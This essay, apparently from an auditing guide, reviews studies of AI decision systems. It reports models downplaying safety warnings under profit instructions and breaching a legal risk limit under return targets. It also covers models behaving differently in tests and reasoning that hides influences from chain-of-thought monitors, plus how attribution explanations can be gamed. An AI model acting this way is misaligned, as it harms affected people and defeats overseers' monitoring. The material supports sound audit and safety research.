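Many companies might mention profit in an AI system's instructions, though few would write in a harmful trade-off. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) of MIT tested the effect of adding one paragraph that mentions profit.

Eight language models, each from a different developer, played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one internal document with an ambiguous warning that workplace injuries were rising, that near-accidents were concentrated on one shift, or that a cleaning product's eye-irritation score fell on the border between two hazard classes. Each document also included a company expert's reassuring interpretation. The model had to rate the severity of the problem and say whether to tell the board.

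All three versions of the instructions included the same company policies, among them a rule to tell the board about safety trends that suggest systemic risk. The baseline version added nothing. The second added a paragraph that began "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" and warned against both needless escalation and missed risks. The third also described the costs of each mistake. Running every combination 50 times gave 3,600 trials.

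| | Baseline | Profit paragraph | Profit paragraph with costs of both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that dismissed the warning | – | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Recommendations to inform the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |

Severity ratings also fell, although the documents were identical. Ratings of "low" were almost absent at baseline (0.3%) but appeared with both profit paragraphs. The models acknowledged the risk in over 99% of their written reasoning in every version, though this doesn't show whether that reasoning can be believed. The rating form didn't distinguish danger to people from damage to the business, so a model could have been rating something different once profit became its objective. That ambiguity less easily explains the fall in recommendations to the board.

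The average increase of 6.8 points is a poor prediction for any particular product, because the models differed widely. Dismissals rose by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model.

A further study of 3,240 trials on four models removed the warnings about escalation and varied only the objective. Profit alone raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and efficiency and growth each raised them by 9.7. A safety objective had no detectable effect (+0.6 points). Combining profit with safety still raised dismissals by 6.4 points, although this result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Adding safety to a profit objective may therefore not prevent the increase in dismissals.

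According to So, the models weren't just following instructions, because a safety instruction didn't make them more cautious. That inference is fairly weak. The company policies already called for caution, so the safety objective may have repeated existing instructions. Each objective also had only about 360 trials, too few to rule out a change of several points in either direction.

The effect is limited to borderline cases. When a danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model escalated it regardless of instructions. Because the borderline cases are ambiguous, the study shows that the paragraph changes decisions, but not that the new decisions are wrong. The main experiment used one fictional firm and one document at a time. A replication in five other industries found a larger average effect, 12 points, but the effect in healthcare was 5.8 points and could have been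 due to chance. The models all date from 2025, and several are small. More reasoning may reduce the effect. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 at the highest reasoning setting.

An auditor of a treatment-approval system can copy the design without settling these questions. They can run the same files with and without each sentence about savings, efficiency or performance. Asking the model whether it would break a rule is a poor substitute. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models as portfolio managers with a legal limit on risky holdings. When a user told them to exceed the limit, none did. When they were given only a target for returns, two broke the limit in more than 90% of their trades.

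### Measuring commission steering

A sales assistant can trade a customer's welfare for its owner's commission without breaking any rule. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to measure this for travel agents. A language model told to maximise the platform's commission writes a message recommending a hotel and flight package. A second message, produced from a plain template, gives the same package's price, commission rate and extras. Another language model, playing the traveller, reads each message and rates the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula combines those ratings with the traveller's budget and the package's value, and determines whether the traveller accepts.

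The difference in acceptance is the steering effect. Over 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model, the increase was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, but a larger sample of 270 pairs showed a statistically significant increase of 3.0 points.

Liu selected travellers who were already close to accepting, so a compliance officer who followed Liu's suggestion and reported the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions would give a misleading figure. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of steering from the effect of friendly wording, since any friendly message, even one written to serve the traveller, might beat a bare template. Messages written under instructions to maximise traveller welfare would have been a better control. Liu's simulation included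 them, but the published comparison didn't use them. An insurer's audit should likewise compare instructions that mention savings with the same instructions with that mention removed.

A study of human participants suggests that the problem is real. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 participants choose e-books, a fifth of which were randomly labelled as sponsored in the system. Liu reports that participants picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time through an AI assistant and 22.4% through ordinary search. Models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language far more for sponsored books than for others, while models told only to place the sponsored books described all the books alike.

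### Exchange rates from stated preferences

Another approach asks a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving $1 million, instead of using case files. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025 with 23 models and 500 outcomes. They gave each outcome the score that best explained a model's choices, then compared scores to get exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. Larger models chose more coherently, which the researchers took as evidence of stable value systems.

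Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found the exchange rates much less stable. They presented five models with 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changed, but for the typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. A change of that size would raise a rate of $3,333 per month of pain to $6,300.

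The rates shifted more than twentyfold for a tenth of pairs, though some of these extreme shifts may be partly due to how the rates are calculated. Each rate is a ratio of scores measured from "no change", so it becomes erratic when an outcome's score is close to zero. Writing a Reddit post is also very different from reviewing medical files, and a system with fixed instructions works in only one context. An auditor can still measure a rate in that context, but shouldn't take one from a published ranking of the model's values.

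A model's answers also depend on the form of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. The price difference a model gave for two offers often did not match the difference implied by its answers about the items themselves.

Even coherent preferences may not affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings that predicted 94% of seven models' further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better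 work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect a difference in quality. Preferences could still affect decisions about patients, but an auditor needs to test those decisions directly.

### When a model recognises the test

Scenario experiments use the planned instructions and files that resemble real ones, but the results may not hold once the system is in use. Insurers edit their instructions after launch, and So's results suggest that one new paragraph can matter. Invented files are usually tidier than real ones, and experiments often allow only a yes or no. Anthropic's prior authorization template also includes an option to put a request on hold, so an auditor who leaves that option out will record refusals that wouldn't happen in use.

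Models can also often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real users. When a test record was compared with a real one, the models rated the test record as more test-like in 76% to 89% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families, so the problem is likely to grow.

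This measures what models can do when asked. It is less clear whether they notice tests unprompted and then act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between recognising a test and changing behaviour in openly available models, though it examined only one model's behaviour in depth. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Searching for such remarks isn't enough, since research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that knowledge about tests can make a model behave more safely without mentioning them.

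If a treatment-approval model treats test files more generously than real ones, the audit will make the insurer look kinder than it is. To check for this before launch, the auditor can mix invented files with real closed cases, names removed, and ask the model in a separate session which are tests. If it can tell them apart, the invented files need rewriting. One thing to check is their style, since the auditor may well have used a language model to write them, and Li and colleagues found that some models' writing looked more test-like than others', whichever model was judging. The auditor can then compare refusal rates for files the model labels as tests and files it labels as real, at the same price and severity. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the flip prices, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

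## Explaining a score by its inputs

Unlike a language model, a scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, and several tools can relate a person's score to those inputs. SHAP and LIME produce feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the score. Counterfactual explanations identify a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. These are different kinds of information, and much of the trouble with the tools comes from people mistaking one kind for the other.

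### Dividing the credit with SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as revealing a person's inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected score, and averaging each input's changes over every possible order of the inputs.

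Suppose a benefit model scores applicants on two inputs, whether they have moved recently and whether their income is irregular. It starts every applicant at 0.10, adds 0.10 for a recent move and 0.20 for irregular income, and adds a further 0.20 if both apply. Half of all applicants have moved recently, half have irregular income, and the two are unrelated. An applicant with both scores 0.60.

| What SHAP has revealed about her | Expected score |
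|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| The recent move | 0.40 |
| The irregular income | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Revealing the move first adds 0.10, and her income then adds 0.20. Revealing her income first adds 0.15, and the move then adds another 0.15. Averaging the two orders gives 0.125 for the move and 0.175 for her income. These sum to 0.30, the gap between her score and the average.

With *d* inputs, the credit for input *j* is

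$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq [d]\setminus j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup j) - v(J)\bigr)$$

Here *v*(*J*) is the expected score when SHAP has revealed only the inputs in *J*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *j*. Amsterdam's 15 inputs have about 1.3 trillion orders, so software needs a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee later developed an exact shortcut with colleagues for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

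The SHAP credits don't show how the applicant's score would have changed if she hadn't moved. It would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, yet SHAP credits the move with only 0.125. This is because SHAP splits the effect of the combination between both inputs and compares her with an average applicant, who may also have moved.

### Fitting a line near one case with LIME

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near the person in question:

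1. Generate invented people by randomly altering her file.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Give each a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance from her file and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a linear one with few inputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The choice of *σ* can determine LIME's explanation. Suppose the applicant earns €1,000 a month, and LIME has generated four people who differ from her only in income.

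| Monthly income | €500 | €900 | €1,000 | €1,100 | €1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If the people at €500 and €1,500 get a hundredth of the weight of the others, the best straight line rises by 0.034 for each extra €100. If all five get equal weight, it falls by 0.027. An auditor could report that a higher income makes an investigation more or less likely, depending on a setting that few readers will ask about. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no straight line that fits if the model curves sharply even close to the person, and they suggest reporting how well the line fits.

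### Searching for the smallest change

A bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 could tell her that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, because people can use them without understanding the model. The software looks for the nearest file *x′* that gets a different decision from the real file *x*:

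$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{decision}(x') \neq \text{decision}(x)$$

Somebody has to choose how to measure the distance *d*. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change to a student's inputs that would give an average predicted grade. For one Black student, the answer depended heavily on how they measured distance.

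| Measure of distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's real data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Raw units, race can take any value | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Raw units, race must be Black or white | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each input's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

A race of −0.3 is meaningless, and a grade average of 5.3 is off the usual four-point scale. The bottom two rows describe plausible students. The search also changed the race of both Black students in the examples to white, which an auditor would want to know.

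A less candid owner could hide such a result. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The model would have accepted a man with an income of €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and €26,000. The first explanation, which mentions gender, changes fewer inputs, but the second is closer on a standard measure of distance with the inputs rescaled. A lender can look at both explanations and then announce whichever measure favours the one it prefers.

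Even an accurate counterfactual is more useful for planning than for contesting a decision. If the city's records wrongly show that an applicant once had to repay a benefit, the software may tell her, correctly, that earning €200 more would have kept her off the list, but this wouldn't lead her to the mistake. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help people find errors in their data, whereas Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider them an inefficient way to find such errors. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes of their own choosing, so the applicant could correct the record and see whether the result changes.

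European law may make counterfactuals more common. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the company owed her an intelligible account of how it had used her data, and couldn't rely on trade secrecy as an absolute defence. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) think the court had something like a counterfactual in mind.

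| Tool | Question it answers | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much does each input contribute to the gap between this score and the average? | The comparison group, and how to fill in unrevealed inputs |
| LIME | Which inputs move the score among people similar to this one? | How similar they must be |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would flip the decision? | How to measure a change |

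### When inputs go together

SHAP has to fill in values for the inputs it hasn't yet revealed to the model. The common version takes these values from other people in the data, so *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes it as splicing two people together. LIME alters inputs independently of each other. When inputs are correlated, both methods can run the model on combinations of values that no real person could have.

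Suppose half the applicants live alone without children and half live in households of five with three children. To explain the score of someone who lives alone, SHAP will combine her household size with another applicant's number of children, which produces a one-person household with three children. The two models below differ only in how they score that impossible household.

| Household size | Children at home | Model A | Model B |
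|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 (five adults) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3 (impossible) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Models A and B treat every possible applicant identically, but for the applicant who lives alone, SHAP assigns household size a value of −0.05 under model A and +0.15 under model B. An auditor would conclude that living alone lowers her score in one model and raises it in the other.

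Another version of SHAP fills in the missing inputs only from people who share the revealed ones. Under both models it credits household size with −0.05, but it has a different problem, which matters for discrimination. Suppose a model receives an applicant's neighbourhood and whether she has a migrant background, but its formula uses only the neighbourhood. It gives 0.40 to residents of the Eastside, where half the applicants live, and 0.10 to everyone else. Migrants make up 80% of applicants from the Eastside and 20% of those from elsewhere. For a migrant on the Eastside, the credits are:

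| Input | Filling in from anyone | Filling in from matching people |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Migrant background | 0 | 0.045 |

The zero correctly describes the formula, and a city could quote it as evidence that migrant background plays no role. The 0.045 reflects that knowing someone is a migrant helps predict her score, but it could mislead an auditor into thinking the formula uses migrant background. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can spread credit between a protected attribute and a proxy such as a ZIP code, and so mislead people about the source of discrimination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting the version that fills in values from anyone by default, and discussing the other when the correlation is meaningful. A simpler way to see the difference between the groups is to compare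 their average scores, which are 0.34 for migrants and 0.16 for other applicants.

Even weak correlations between inputs can make importance rankings unreliable. Cickovic and Serafino, who work on model review at the Bank of England, ran 500 simulations for *Explainability in machine learning*, a staff blog post of June 2026. Each simulation used 50,000 invented records with 50 inputs and an outcome calculated as a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model and compared the importance rankings from SHAP, LIME and two other methods with the ranking by true weights. A rank agreement of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the inputs were independent, agreement was close to 1. When the median correlation between inputs was 0.20, typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative.

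Some of that drop may not come from errors in the explanation tools, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. If a model relied on a correlated stand-in, a tool that ranked the stand-in highly would have described the model correctly. The result is strong evidence against using these tools to find what causes defaults or unlawful claims, but it's less clear how badly they do at showing what a model uses. For either purpose, Cickovic and Serafino usefully advise reporting credit for groups of related inputs and testing how the score responds to "what if" changes.

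### What an attribution cannot reveal

A positive SHAP credit for income doesn't imply that raising income would raise the score, though people often assume it does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the credits add up to the gap between the person's score and the average. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

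Choose a person, an input, and two ways the score might respond when that input changes within some range around her value, such as rising or falling. An auditor sees only the attribution and has to say which response the model has. Sensitivity is the auditor's worst-case chance of recognising a rising score, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. If the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as ordinary neural networks, then

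$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The limit is easiest to understand with one input, where the SHAP value is the person's score minus the average. If an applicant with an income of €1,000 scores 0.30 and the average is 0.20, income gets +0.10. Near €1,000, the score could still rise or fall steeply with income, as long as the scores of people with very different incomes keep the average at 0.20. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that for any credit given to an input, and any way the score responds to changes near the person's value, some model in the class has both.

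The theorem therefore rules out two common inferences. A positive credit doesn't show that increasing the input would raise the score, and a credit of zero doesn't show that changing the input would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite medical researchers who relied on the second inference in a study of cancer trials, treating entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

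The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't mean that every attribution misleads. SHAP recovers how a linear model responds, and an auditor who knows that a model is simple can infer more. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME or counterfactuals. To test attributions in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five sets of tabular data and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

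The proposed alternative is to change the input and rerun the model many times. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to catch more than 90% of models whose output moved by over 1% when the inputs changed by 5%, with no false alarms. This result assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. A scoring model can process 20,000 files very quickly.

### Disagreement and disguise

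By 2022, researchers had shown that LIME, SHAP and other methods often give different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. Data scientists interviewed by Krishna and others said they regularly encountered such disagreements, and *XALIGN* (2026) notes that these data scientists had no streamlined way to make sense of them. Anyone who wants a particular explanation can try several tools and keep the result that comes closest to it.

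In 2020 Slack and others showed that a firm can also hide discrimination by changing the model. They built models that discriminated against real people but produced harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. Both tools test a model on unrealistic, invented people. If the model can distinguish them from real applicants, it can score the real ones by race and the invented ones by something innocuous, and the explanation will mostly describe the innocuous rule. Volkswagen's software similarly changed how its cars ran when it detected an emissions test. An auditor can defend against this kind of deception by running the model on real files and changing one fact at a time, within realistic limits.

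In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define an explanation of one person's score as informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other people, beyond what the score itself already shows. SHAP is informative in this sense if the model is a decision tree of limited depth, but not if the tree can be arbitrarily complicated. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how sharply the score can change. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence of such a limit along with the explanations. Günther and colleagues add that uninformative explanations may still be fine for exploring data or debugging code.

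Retraining a model can also change how its inputs rank in importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and order every input without ties. In their survey, the rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a credit model, for instance, income might be the top factor in about half of 20 retrained versions and the ratio of debt to income in the other half. Averaging over 25 or more models brings reversals below 1%, but inputs that matter equally are then tied.

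Caraker and colleagues conclude that the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant could depend on chance. This goes somewhat further than their result, which concerns how inputs rank across all applicants, not the reasons for one decision. Each ranking may also be correct for its own model. An audit of one fixed model should be repeated after every retraining, and also after a change of model type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP explained models of different types differently even when they made the same predictions.

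Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell that a firm had picked a convenient counterfactual. The auditor mostly couldn't, even with full access to the firm's procedure, because cherry-picking changed the quality of explanations by less than it varied among honest ones. They recommend standardised, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating afterwards. In a pre-deployment audit, the owner could commit to a single distance measure, software package and random seed before producing any explanations.

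### Leads for finding faults

Attribution tools have a good record of finding mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers of 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. They also mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers predicted the diagnosis. Such a leak would be obvious if an explanation listed the ID number among the most important inputs.

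Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, based on data from 147,000 procedures. They divided the model's error, rather than its predictions, among the inputs. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the chart for one of the rooms jumped at that point. The charts also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's record system that affected the input for general anaesthesia.

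These uses remain valid despite the impossibility theorem because they don't rely on the attribution alone. When it identifies an input, someone checks the records or the code. Concluding that an input doesn't matter because it isn't among the top inputs is much less reliable. If race or an ID number is missing from that list, the auditor still has to test whether changing it alters the decision.

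### Models that people can read

Instead of explaining a complicated model afterwards, a developer can build one that people can read. The explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces to Microsoft Research, is a popular example, and Amsterdam used one for its welfare pilot. It computes

$$s = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

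Each *f<sub>i</sub>* is a curve showing how much one input contributes at every possible value. The optional *f<sub>ij</sub>* terms cover pairs of inputs, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), turns the total, *s*, into a probability. The training software starts with flat curves and improves them one input at a time with small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that each step is kept small so that the order of the inputs hardly matters. It also cites tests in which these models performed about as well as black-box ones.

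Suppose a benefit model without pair terms has a starting value of −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. An applicant's income adds 0.6, her recent move adds 0.4, and her benefit history subtracts 0.3. Her total is −1.5, or 18%. If the curve for moves shows −0.1 for people who haven't moved, the auditor can calculate that her total without the move would have been −2.0, or 12%. This explanation is faithful because it is the model's calculation itself, and it doesn't require inventing any applicants.

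Reading the curves can prevent serious mistakes. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) examined a model of this general kind that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its curve for asthma showed that it predicted a lower risk for patients with the condition. The likely reason is that asthma patients get earlier and more intensive treatment, so a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait might have withheld the care that kept them alive. Removing the effect of asthma reduced accuracy by only 0.0004. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and Chajewska, 2023) used health records to show that curves can also reveal problems with missing data. For example, if a hospital replaces missing blood pressures with the average, the curve may have a spike at that value.

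Readable models also have technical limits. Adding terms for pairs of inputs makes them more accurate, but *BAM* (2026) finds that the resulting functions often become too complex to audit, and proposes restricting them to simple shapes. Pair terms also make the curves ambiguous, because effects can be divided between single inputs and pairs in more than one way (*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, 2025). Part of the effect of income can therefore appear in a pair term that the auditor skips. A bump in a curve may also be noise. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that measuring this uncertainty normally takes a lot of computing, and offers a method that needs less.

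### What the curves leave out

An auditor could read every curve correctly and still approve a harmful model, because the curves show how the inputs relate to the training label but not whether the label was the right one. If the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had been perfectly readable, its curves would have shown predicted costs rising with each additional illness, as a doctor would expect, but not that Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients.

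Explaining a score by its inputs only partly reveals proxies. In the Eastside example, a curve would show that the neighbourhood adds to the score, but not that 80% of applicants from there are migrants. An auditor needs data on group membership to find that out. A seemingly neutral input, such as the length of a tenancy, could also be a proxy without anyone suspecting it.

The curves also stay the same when conditions change. The curves of Amsterdam's model would have looked identical whether 50% or 7% of new applications warranted investigation. In the hospital that Lundberg and colleagues studied, knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at first improved the predictions. New technology and staffing then changed how long its treatment took, and the same input made the predictions worse. A reader could not have learned this from the original curve, because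 the evidence was in the newer cases.

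## The reasons a language model writes down

A language model that reviews treatment requests can write a page of plain English that works through the case. Researchers call this text a chain of thought when the model writes it before its answer. The model might write that the coverage policy requires a recent CT scan, that the scan in the file is eight months old, and that the request therefore fails.

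The written reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its decision. A language model generates each word from all the words before it, so the reasoning feeds into the answer, and on hard problems models do much better with it than without it. But the model can still draw on the whole case file when it writes the answer. The price of the treatment could affect that answer directly, or influence the reasoning, without appearing anywhere in what the model writes.

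Auditors also need to know which text they are reading. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. A summary may leave out hesitations and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A refusal letter is even further from the raw reasoning, because it is also written to be clear and to comply with policy.

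### Planting a hint

The standard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful uses a planted hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor chose C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
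4. Have a second language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, it scores 30%. The test doesn't require understanding the model's internals, because the auditor planted the hint and so knows what caused the switch.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, as Turpin and others had found with older models in 2023. Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint.

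A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of its written reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, and no readable text could list everything that influenced an answer. How much an omission matters to an audit depends on which fact is missing. A treatment recommendation doesn't need to mention every normal blood result, but if price influenced the decision and the coverage rules exclude price, leaving it out hides a rule violation that the auditor needs to know about.

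### Irrelevant details in ordinary prompts

Real case files rarely contain a professor's guess at the answer, but they contain plenty of irrelevant details. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether models report being influenced by such details. Seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, made everyday choices, answered hard exam questions, wrote code, and rated essays, job applicants, emergency patients and creative writing. The irrelevant details included a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde and the fact that an essay's author was the grader's boss.

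Each detail came in two versions, one where it was a casual aside and one where the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had done so. Another language model, the monitor, then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a role. This task was easier than it would be in practice, because Duzan and Cooper Stickland told the monitor which detail to look for.

When the user asked for concealment, the monitor caught between 60% and 94% of the changed answers, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. When the same detail was only an aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third, and stayed about the same in the fourth. A test in which someone orders the model to deceive can therefore overstate how well monitoring works on ordinary files. For the Claude models, the monitor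 saw only a summary of the reasoning, but an insurer using them would also see only a summary.

The most awkward result for developers is that instructions meant to reduce bias can make it harder to detect without removing it. In the everyday choices, Duzan and Cooper Stickland told the models to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, or to start their reasoning with a confident phrase. The irrelevant details still changed the answers, but detection fell from 16% to as low as 5%. An insurer that tells its system to "consider only the clinical criteria" might likewise remove a bias from the reasoning but leave it in the decisions. In So's study, the profit paragraph also changed decisions without changing how often the reasoning acknowledged the risk.

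### When the model needs its reasoning

One explanation for these failures is that the questions were too easy. If a model can reach its answer without writing anything, the text may only justify an answer it already has. Emmons and others argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is much more reliable for monitoring when the model needs it to solve the problem. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found some support for this. When they split an aside into a chain of facts that the model had to connect, detection of changed answers rose from 12% to 51%.

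*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) tested the idea on difficult medical diagnoses. A small model, Qwen3-8B, read a patient's record and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers deleted one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 answers, each with its reasoning, to see how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. They then looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without reasoning.

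Let *p*₁ be how often the model gives an answer when the fact is in the file, and *p*₀ how often it gives the same answer without the fact. The share of those answers that must have depended on the fact is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

For example, if a system refuses 50% of the time when the file states the patient's age and 40% when it doesn't, at least a fifth of the refusals in the first group depended on age. If only 2% of the refusals in that group come with reasoning that uses age, then at most a tenth of the refusals that depended on age have reasoning that uses it. The formula applies to a set of answers and can't show which refusals depended on age.

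For the thyroid cases, *R* averaged at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a hormone treatment. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor, so a doctor who read it would usually not have learned that sex mattered. This doesn't show that the model discriminated, because using a patient's sex in a diagnosis may be medically sensible.

Bürger and colleagues also checked whether the patient's sex had influenced the answer only after the reasoning was finished. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, inserted the sex at the point where the model settled on a diagnosis, and forced an immediate answer. This had only about 7% of the effect of including the sex from the start. Sex had therefore influenced the answer mostly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, although the model did not give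 it as a reason.

The largest model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger models that insurers can buy. The measure used in the experiments would also give a perfect score to a model that listed every fact in the file as influential, even though a refusal letter that did this would be useless to the patient.

### True reasons and useful warnings

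An auditor might use the reasoning to tell a patient why the system refused her request, which requires the text to state the true causes. An auditor might also use it to catch a particular kind of misconduct, such as refusing expensive treatments that meet the rules. For that, it's enough if the text and the decision together contain clues that a monitor can recognise, which researchers call monitorability. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of either monitorability or truthful explanation doesn't establish the other, and their two experiments show how a text can have only one of them.

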